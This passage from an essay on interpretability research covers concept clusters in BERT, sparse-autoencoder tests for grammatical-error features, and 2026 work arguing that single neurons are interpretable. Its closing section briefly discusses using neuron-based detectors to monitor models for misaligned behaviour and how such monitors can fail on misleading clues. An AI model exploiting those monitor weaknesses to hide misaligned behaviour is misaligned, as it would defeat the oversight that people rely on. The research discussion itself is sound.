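*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi et al., 2022) clustered BERT's word vectors by similarity and only then compared the clusters with human categories such as parts of speech. Some clusters matched. Others, such as those of animals or demographic groups, followed no existing scheme, and several combined meaning, grammar and word form. A pipeline assigns those three properties at separate stages, so these combined clusters don't belong to any one stage. Lower layers had more clusters based on shallow properties of words,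 and higher layers had more based on meaning, which roughly matches the pipeline's order even though the clustering didn't use its categories.

### Sparse autoencoders and grammatical errors

Sparse autoencoders take the search for a network's own categories further. They describe each vector h inside a network as a sum of fixed directions:

h ≈ b + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

The directions dⱼ and the constant vector b are the same for all inputs. The strengths zⱼ change with the input, and training keeps most of them at zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* traces the method to the sparse coding that Olshausen and Field used on photographs. Each direction becomes a candidate feature, without anyone supplying a list of categories.

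The method became popular because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers argued in the Transformer Circuits Thread that neurons are not natural units for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A recent test on grammar shows how a template can return after researchers have found the features. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* looks for features that detect grammatical errors in six models, from GPT-2 to a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The researchers ranked features by how much more active they were on the ungrammatical sentence of each BLiMP pair than on the grammatical one, then switched off the top candidates. A true error detector should pass three tests. Switching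 it off should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, leave the probability of grammatical ones almost unchanged, and affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

Depending on the model, 6 to 13 of the 13 areas of grammar passed the first test. Only one area, in GPT-2, passed all three tests in the same layer with statistically significant results, and none did in the other five models. Switching off the features for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and of grammatical ones by 0.23. These features seem to affect the probability of sentences in general, whether or not they are grammatical.

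The researchers suggest that their ranking may have missed the right features, that the autoencoders may have merged those features with others, or that the features may be spread over several layers. The models may also lack the linguists' category "ungrammatical". A model could prefer "the keys are" because it expects a plural verb, without marking "the keys is" as an error.

### Single neurons in 2026

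In 2026 several groups argued that researchers had given up on neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not need to train an autoencoder before studying a network.

Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the broadest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). The paper treats a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that about 90% of these responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron that looks like a mixture has often extended its original job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself",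 which doesn't contain "iy".

The essay also withdraws a finding from *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, about a network that spread car information over dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other example. The finding had been one of the best-known cases of a network storing an intermediate result in a way no engineer would.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests how well short descriptions of neurons work. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong responses well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The second test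 is harder, because random text is easy to rule out in the first.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" both when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone who saw only the inputs might think the neuron mixes computer security with religion. An automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John".

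Some evidence points the other way. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that AlexNet's neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than its principal components, the directions along which its activity varies most. And a network of understandable neurons can still be too large to understand. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

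These studies find units without a list of categories, but people bring human categories back in when they name the units. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. Tigges and colleagues make the same point, so they group a neuron's responses by their causes and effects within the network before asking what the texts that trigger them have in common. This makes the grouping less dependent on human judgement, but the description is still in English, which has short names mainly for categories that people already use. A prediction test can expose a bad name, but it is less likely to expose a familiar name that fits the common cases and misses rare ones, as "Colorado" would for a neuron that occasionally responds to tornadoes.

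### When to rely on a template

How much evidence a template needs depends on its purpose. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to decompose models completely to present-day safety work, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour and finding its causes. Monitoring needs a different kind of evidence from finding causes.

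A monitor has to detect something reliably, whether or not the network has a category for it. Human labels work well for this. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The main danger is that the monitor relies on a clue that fails in practice. A red-light probe that partly relies on the car's speed, as the probes of Xiao and colleagues may have done, could miss a red light that a fast car is about to run. Anyone who uses a template for monitoring should therefore test it on cases where the obvious clues are misleading.

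A causal claim has to be tested with an intervention and against an alternative explanation. Before looking inside the network, the researcher should write down the template, at least one alternative, and a swap for which the two predict different outputs. The alternative could be another annotation scheme or a simple rule about the distance between words. She should then report the share of inputs on which the template's predictions hold, and study the remaining inputs with a method that doesn't use its labels. Researchers who expect networks to rebuild the old stages could accept this rule because it lets them keep their labels and precise hypotheses, and doubters could accept it because the template can fail and what it leaves out has to be studied.
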